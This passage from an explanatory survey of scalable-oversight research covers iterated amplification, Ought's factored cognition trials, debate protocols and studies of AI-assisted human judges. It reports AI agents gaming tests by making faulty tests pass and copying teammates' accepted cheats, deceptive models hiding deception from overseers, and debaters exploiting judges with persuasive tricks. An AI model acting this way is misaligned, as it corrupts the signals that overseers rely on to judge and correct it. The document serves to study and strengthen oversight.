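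Such an aim need not be sinister. Hubinger gives the example of a model that chooses its answers partly to improve its future accuracy. The person it is learning to imitate also consults it, so it might give simpler and less useful answers to make that person easier to predict. He suggests checking that a model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the tree of people would say, regardless of the consequences. This check might be easier than looking for deception directly.

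He also suggests that a person assisted by the previous model should inspect each new one, since that overseer is at least as strong as the system the new model learned to copy. But a model that compresses what the system does can become stronger than the system, and the method needs some compression to be practical. A deceptive model might also hide its deception from an overseer stronger than itself. Overseers have less to inspect when a model solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

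Testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes a million random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, which would mean thousands of failures over a billion uses. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that people need ways to estimate how common catastrophic inputs are even when they can't find any.

A natural response is to combine several imperfect safeguards. As with voting, the benefit depends on whether their failures are independent. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad models will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions.

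### Traits across rounds of training

If a bad trait gets into a model, later rounds might strengthen it, keep it or gradually remove it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show a trait, then trained each later model on the outputs of the one before it.

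When each new model started from the original and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers or documents, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. In some runs it persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 from the fourth round on. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials with documents.

With chat answers, the growth of traits was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing with 26. When the researchers repeated that run ten times with different random choices, the trait never grew. Where traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emojis.

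With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably. The researchers trained a model to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's, and continued each round from the latest model. The text often stayed coherent, although sentences became shorter. Restarting from the original model each round nearly always prevented the growth.

Neither set-up matches iterated amplification, since no person or group of copies improved the answers between rounds. But the results suggest that imitation is safer than approval training in this respect, and that restarting from a clean model helps. The 2018 experiments fall between these cases because they used imitation but kept training the same model throughout. The tests also used only 12 questions per trait and an AI judge that could score only visible behaviour. A trait that merely persists can still do harm, because each round makes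 the model more able to act on it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem came with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

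In most of the experiments, the agents ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and many could read a shared record of their teammates' work. These figures come from several of those experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
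| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as a form of permission and also learn from it a way to get past the test.

Copying like this would remove the benefit of voting. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, a majority cheats about 1.4% of the time. If the second and third agents see the first one's work after the system has accepted it, and each copies a cheat 94% of the time, a majority cheats about 7% of the time, which is no better than using a single agent. MAKER avoided this problem because calls voting on the same move were made without access to one another's answers.

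Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours. It rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing in the record marked the cheats as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The spread had limits. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. But the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

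Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent discovered a cheat on its own and that the cheat spread through a shared library of accepted proofs.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it had. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. An amplified system would need to check answers before it stores them for other workers to use, since correcting the record afterwards undoes only part of the damage.

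## What happened when people worked in small pieces

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification used puzzles with known rules, so they did not test whether people can divide up real problems. Ought tested this directly. The strong form of its factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can split any thinking task into self-contained pieces that take one person about ten minutes each. A piece is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. Someone working on part of a hard physics problem need not even know that it is about physics, whereas members of an ordinary project team usually know what the project is.

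The hypothesis is about whether workers can solve hard problems in pieces. If trustworthy workers can't, they would be safe but not very useful, and developers would have a strong incentive to build capable systems another way.

Ought ran its experiments with people because the language models of 2019 were too weak for open-ended reasoning. It trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to break down estimates such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, which is the frog's volume divided by a cell's volume. The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) also argued for studying people, particularly on tasks that machine learning could not yet do. Ten-minute pieces of work also suit later training, because recording many people working for ten minutes is much easier than recording anyone for ten years.

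### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a trial called Relay for Ought. A programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the work. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain of programmers had succeeded.

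The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours is enough for 32 problems.

This comparison is a little unfair to the relay. Many chains were short, and Ought notes that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either. Four of the chains show how much the results varied:

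| Problem | Ten-minute turns | Maximum total time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by about 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

The 41 players on the longest chain had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

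One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the next step in the notes was self-contained. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the rest of the problem. People could do self-contained pieces when they got them, but creating those pieces was hard because it required understanding the whole problem.

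Players also had little chance to improve. Ought's interim count was 281 turns among 98 players, fewer than three each on average, and people usually needed several turns to get a feel for the game. They had to learn to put the next player in a better position, even if that meant making less progress themselves. It helped to restate the problem in simpler terms, mark which tasks were ready to start, and write tests for finished parts. A good test might have caught the one-line bug.

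### Reading questions in 90 seconds

Relay let players divide the work however they liked, but Mosaic, another app from Ought, required users to break it into a tree of questions and sub-questions. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations used Mosaic in seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each workspace.

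A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem. That seems right, because any of the participants could presumably have answered an SAT question alone. The sessions therefore measured how much harder the questions become when the work is divided, and could not show whether a group can do something that none of its members can.

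The 90-second limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limits on how much each person could read and write, such as 400 characters per workspace. It also added "oracles", participants with full information and unlimited time who answered sub-questions that a group could clearly have handled. This let the others concentrate on the difficult branches, but any success depended on someone having correctly judged which branches were easy.

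### From dividing the work to dividing the checking

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and began asking them to check answers in pieces, which is called factored evaluation. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would say whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request for that list. There were four reasons for the change:

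1. Experts can already produce good answers to many questions, and so may AI systems trained on whole tasks. If people can check those answers, nobody has to rebuild the same ability out of small pieces.
2. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one.
3. Producing answers to interesting questions in pieces took extremely large trees. Ought could have oracles fill in the easy branches and let an adversary choose which of the others to test, but that was already close to factored evaluation.
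4. Demonstrations alone are not enough to train a model that can't copy them exactly, because they don't show which departures from the example are worse than others. Factored evaluation gives the model a score to improve.

The last reason is effectively a choice of approval training over imitation, even though approval training tends to reward answers that are merely convincing. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* is about how to get useful work from experts who care only about their score, when it is too hard to tell good work from bad. Ought's next experiments therefore included an expert who tried to deceive the judge.

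### A judge who can read 650 characters

The game started with a question about an album review on Pitchfork, a music website, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was never all of it. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a wrong answer meant to sound plausible.

The judge could ask up to six further questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, again one honestly and one maliciously, and a new judge decided between those answers in the same way. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where in it a quote appeared, so a judge always had some evidence that the malicious expert couldn't fake.

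Checking answers in pieces also needed large trees of questions. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questioning take 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on a tree with 42 sub-questions over 195 assignments. The work ran for over two months, and no one chose an answer to the original question.

Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. The number of judges then grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree, as in a debate. But the result depends on the honest expert steering towards the branch that exposes the lie.

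Ought expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. Participants invented some, but many relied on the particular rules or on features of album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people should concentrate on strategy, ideally people with some background in probability and logic. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, and then following it. Saunders also suggested having each expert write out a complete argument in a standard format before any checking began.

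Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and a malicious expert could win because of a single mistake. Ought planned to give each piece to several people and let them vote. Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these questions.

### Checking arguments one step at a time

A study that Ought published in January 2020 tested a simpler arrangement, in which experts finished the whole argument before the judges saw any of it. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotes from the review that undermined the argument.

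The arguments came in three sizes. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotes. A judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. For the top step, the judge assumed that all the subclaims were true and assessed whether the main claim followed. An argument passed only if every step passed.

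The study covered 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. Any success at the other depths therefore had to come from the arguments.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile of them, where the 50th is the median and the 1st is close to the lowest estimate, and checking whether it exceeded a threshold. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to maximize recall (the share of true claims that pass) while keeping precision (the share of passed claims that are true) above 80%.

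| Depth | Claims passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In the depth 0 row, judges with no evidence achieved perfect precision, but this means little because only two claims passed and both happened to be true. The result at depth 2, where 10 of the 11 passed claims were true, is harder to dismiss. If the settings had been fixed in advance, the chance of doing that well by picking 11 of the 49 claims at random would be less than 0.2%. But Ought tried many settings to find a good one, which makes a fluke more likely, and it's hard to say by how much.

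Other settings gave much worse results with the same depth-2 judgements:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A precision of 0.60 is not much better than chance. Since 24 of the 49 claims were true, passing claims at random would give a precision of about 0.49.

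The good results came from using the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates, which gives almost every judge a veto. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. So it was mainly a sceptical minority who caught the bad arguments.

Vetoes also reject good arguments, and they reject more of them as arguments get longer. The depth-2 trees had about four steps on average. If every step in an argument for a true claim passes equally often and independently, a recall of 0.42 means that each step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. To keep recall at 0.42, each step would have to pass about 96% of the time. Ought expected larger trees to improve results, partly because each step could be simpler, but for that to happen, the simpler steps would have to make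 judges much more reliable.

Ought also examined nine false claims that had passed. In eight, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The expert arguing for it showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes from the review, and none of them showed that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting opponents make claims of their own.

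Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread across too much text. A review can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without calling it good in any one sentence, and a few short quotes don't convey that impression. This resembles the problem Christiano raised about know-how that people can use only when they see a lot at once. Bigger trees might help if people can put the overall impression into words.

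Ought acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they knew what the experiment was for. The study also couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read. That comparison matters most for amplification, which depends on deeper trees doing what shallow ones can't.

### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

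John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that failures like Relay's were predictable and are evidence against dividing up hard problems in general. He wrote this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were usually more charitable.

His main evidence came from ordinary working life. Companies have strong reasons to get good at dividing intellectual work, and in his experience they are still bad at it. For example, he expected a business owner who knew both the law and what she wanted from a contract to write a much better one than an owner and a lawyer working together. He blamed poor coordination more than bad intentions, since most people in a bureaucracy are honestly trying to help. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But recursion requires people to divide nearly every sub-problem too, and a single one they can't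 divide may spoil the result.

An engineer who agreed with him described why a team of ten can design a better device than any one member could. The members constantly explain things to each other, until their understanding of the task largely overlaps. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see that. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

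Wentworth had also heard from a Relay participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If that is accurate, dividing the work contributed little to some of the four successes. But the players on Prize Strings did build on one another's progress.

Rohin Shah replied that he had expected Relay to go badly and was still hopeful about the approach. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, which he roughly estimated at over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes. Since both men expected Relay to fail, its failure is little evidence for one man's view over the other's.

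Shah also gave reasons why AI systems might succeed where people had failed. Copies of one model could all be trying to do the task, without office politics. Developers could put a lot of effort into a protocol for working together because they would need to do it only once for the model, whereas each person in an organisation has to learn the protocol separately. The trees could also be far larger, since after 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per worker, a model would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

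Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if so much depends on the protocol, researchers should be testing protocols on people now. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. A bigger tree wouldn't have helped the 41 Relay players unless someone in it had found the bug.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, defended the point about shared aims. He noted that economists mostly explain inefficiency in organisations by people's different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems, which he thought were largely problems of information. Another commenter described his group house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, yet they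 spent hours each week negotiating rules about take-out food and walks with friends. They stopped only when they put a price on infection risk and let each person decide what was worth paying for.

The protocol argument is probably the best reason not to treat Ought's results as conclusive. Relay mostly used strangers with little practice, and Ought kept changing the rules of its other games as it learned, so none of these trials shows what a practised team with a well-designed protocol could do. They do show that people don't learn good ways of dividing problems just by trying to win. Language models can now complete work split into a very large number of steps, as MAKER did with its million moves, but people had supplied MAKER's strategy. GPT-5.2 also did much better on long problems when people gave it hints on how to split them, so dividing up a problem, which held back Ought's volunteers,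 is still difficult for much more capable systems.

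## How AI can help a human judge, and what trials found

Ought's judges had to check arguments without AI help. Today a person judging a long answer can have one model look for flaws in it, question another model about it, or watch two models argue over it. The person still makes the decision, so the training signal comes from human judgement. In trials, though, people with such help have often done no better than if they had accepted the AI's answer.

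### Critics and advisers

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws in an answer. This helps the judge because checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching the whole answer for flaws. For example, a critic might flag a transit plan for counting the same passengers on two lines, and a person could check that against the plan's tables in a few minutes.

Critics also miss flaws and report flaws that don't exist. OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to find bugs in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that it did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. When an answer key exists, software can filter out bad criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and training keeps a criticism only if it is relevant and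 the stronger model's revised answer is correct.

A judge can also question a model directly, which researchers call consultancy. She can ask about individual facts, or ask again in a new conversation to see whether the replies agree. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats such a conversation as a proof in which a weak checker questions a powerful system that may be lying. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a false claim gets past each check 30% of the time, for either reason, and the checks are independent, it gets past five checks about 0.2% of the time. But a model that is consistently wrong would pass every check for contradictions.

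The adviser also controls most of what the judge sees. In a 2023 experiment with human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to point out that evidence.

### Debate

The debate game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 works like this:

1. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question.
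2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the statements and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

A debater can support a claim with several smaller claims, and the opponent chooses which one to dispute next. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. The opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for one input. The model goes through the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on outside code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of that code is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the change.

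If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, an argument six levels deep has a million claims at the bottom, and the debate reaches only one of them. Checking one claim can be enough because a valid argument for a false conclusion must rest on at least one false claim, while an honest debater's argument has none. An opponent who can always spot the false claim can follow it down to something the judge can check.

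Debate can settle questions in the complexity class PSPACE for a similar reason. Suppose the question is whether the first player in some board game can force a win. She can if she has a move that leaves her another good move whatever the other player replies, and so on to the end. There are far too many possible games to examine, but two perfect players settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to follow it. A judge who reads a single argument with no opponent can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

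Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so the copy can't adjust its answers to fit. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this further extends the range of problems debate can handle, to the complexity class NEXP.

These results assume perfect players. For debate to work with real models, refuting a lie must be easier than telling one, and judges must notice the refutation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that persuasive tricks such as needless jargon moved 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

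### Obfuscated arguments

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. So the debater splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven ranges of 13 and claims for each one that it contains no factor. The first six claims are true, but the last is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97. The honest opponent picks the range from 80 to 92, then the number 89, and the judge confirms the factor with one division.

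Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Standard tests quickly show it isn't prime, so both debaters know one range contains a factor. But no publicly known method finds such a factor in a reasonable time, so the opponent can only guess which range to dispute. If he guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. The judge can't solve this by siding with the opponent whenever nobody can find an error, because then true claims with similar arguments would also lose.

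Obfuscation also arose spontaneously in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier version of debate avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For the program change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and so lose most of the benefit of examining only the disputed part.

### Prover-estimator debate

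Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator only gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. This subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.
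5. In the last round, a human judgement settles the claim.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is in the direction she named, and loses if it is in the other direction. An estimator who can't find a flaw can therefore still win, as long as the prover can't find one in his probabilities.

In the example with the huge number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the seven ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to contain it. Every "no factor here" claim then gets a probability of 6/7, and the prover's overall claim gets a probability of 0. Suppose someone could immediately check whether a range contains a factor. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 6/7 is too low, she has a 6/7 chance of being right and gaining 1/7, and a 1/7 chance of being wrong and losing 6/7. Her average gain is 6/7 × 1/7 − 1/7 × 6/7 = 0. To do better, she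 would have to know where the factor is.

The proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't reliably tell from the truth, and that the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover when there are few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 2 million for seven and a billion for ten.

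Even an honest prover can lose, because the estimator can defeat a fragile argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of studies do, a quarter of those must be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, if an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, one error in a random step is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ = 100.

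The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 for the drug claim and one in 100 million for the 100-step argument. Such a small reward would be hard to detect in training.

The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. It rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, but the estimator can still win when a claim is false. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim itself. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem and changed the definition of stability to the one above. The guarantee still assumes the human judgement in the last round is correct, so it doesn't address mistakes that judges share.

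### Testing help when the experimenters know the answer

Researchers can't score judges on questions that nobody can answer. In a sandwiching test, they instead choose questions on which the judges know less than the model and experts know more than both. For example, people without medical training might judge a model's answers about surgery, and surgeons would supply the correct answers. Another method is to hide information from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters can read.

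Assisted judges should be more accurate than both similar people working alone and the AI working alone. If they do no better than the unaided people, the help is worthless. If they do worse than the AI, simply accepting its answers would have given a better training signal. Researchers should also report how judges do on the questions the AI gets wrong, because judges are there to catch those errors.

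Many experiments use a weaker comparison, setting debate against an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusts this adviser completely scores 50%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it prefers, is a cleaner comparison. A judge who completely trusts a model that is right 75% of the time then scores 75%.

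Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the mixed early results on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help readers. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, when no information was hidden from AI judges, they didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

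### Two studies of people checking a model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared simple kinds of help with open consultancy. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three questions in four.

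In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Half first read arguments a model had written for each answer. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after, and the second score was significantly below the model's 75%. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments gave no significant overall benefit.

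People who had seen the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, and in general they moved less towards the model's answer. This is the help a judge most needs, but the researchers hadn't planned the accuracy comparison in advance, and each participant faced only one question that the model got wrong.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong when asked directly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply supported the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Checking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

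The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. For each question, they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, which came to about 16 hours of research per person. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could look up to check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers.

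One reason may be that the lists were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each right answer.

Online research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence for what we already believe. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who looks them up may count each one as support for its conclusion.

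A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers made judges less accurate, but it seems worth testing whether judges do better if they research a question before seeing the model's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was larger in a replication, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

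The reanalysis suggests that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and the model gets 60% of the rest right. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, without the person judging any of the model's arguments. This advantage would shrink as models learn what people know. Harder questions could also explain the pattern, since they would lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The researchers also found no such pattern in reading comprehension. The reanalysis therefore weakens the earlier result but doesn't overturn it.

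### More hopeful results for debate

Debate has improved human judgement in newer trials. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with AI advisers, and could ask the advisers questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

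People did better with debate than alone. The 10-point lead over the single adviser is weaker evidence for debate, because that adviser had to defend the wrong side about half the time. When the adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, about half of them abandoned it. This is good evidence that one persuasive model can mislead people, but it doesn't show that debate is better than an adviser trying to be right.

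Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single adviser did not improve it. When several people's judgements were combined in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

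These judges were still much less accurate than GPT-5.2, which the researchers counted as weaker than the debaters and which got 84.9% of the questions right before it saw any debate. The judges would have been right far more often if they had accepted its answers instead of reading the arguments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's own accuracy to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues therefore warn against relying on weaker AI judges alone.

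Their survey of other work from 2026 also covers debate's main purpose, which is training models. In one experiment, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's ratings. In another, it made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Combining human and AI ratings

A person who is less accurate than a model can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. The model can answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to people. This is one form of human-AI complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone.

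Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by having people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences from real replies by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The AI rater, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, and a vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

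The researchers then tried nine ways of giving AI help to the people rating those difficult sentences. Only showing them the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, improved their accuracy significantly. This helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-round debate, had no significant effect either way.

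When raters saw only the evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, clearly better than people or the AI alone. The researchers chose the cut-off for passing sentences to people after seeing the results, which may slightly inflate this figure, though a range of cut-offs beat the AI. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence stopped making a significant difference. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Passing difficult sentences to unaided people still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

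The gains were smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found that passing questions between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

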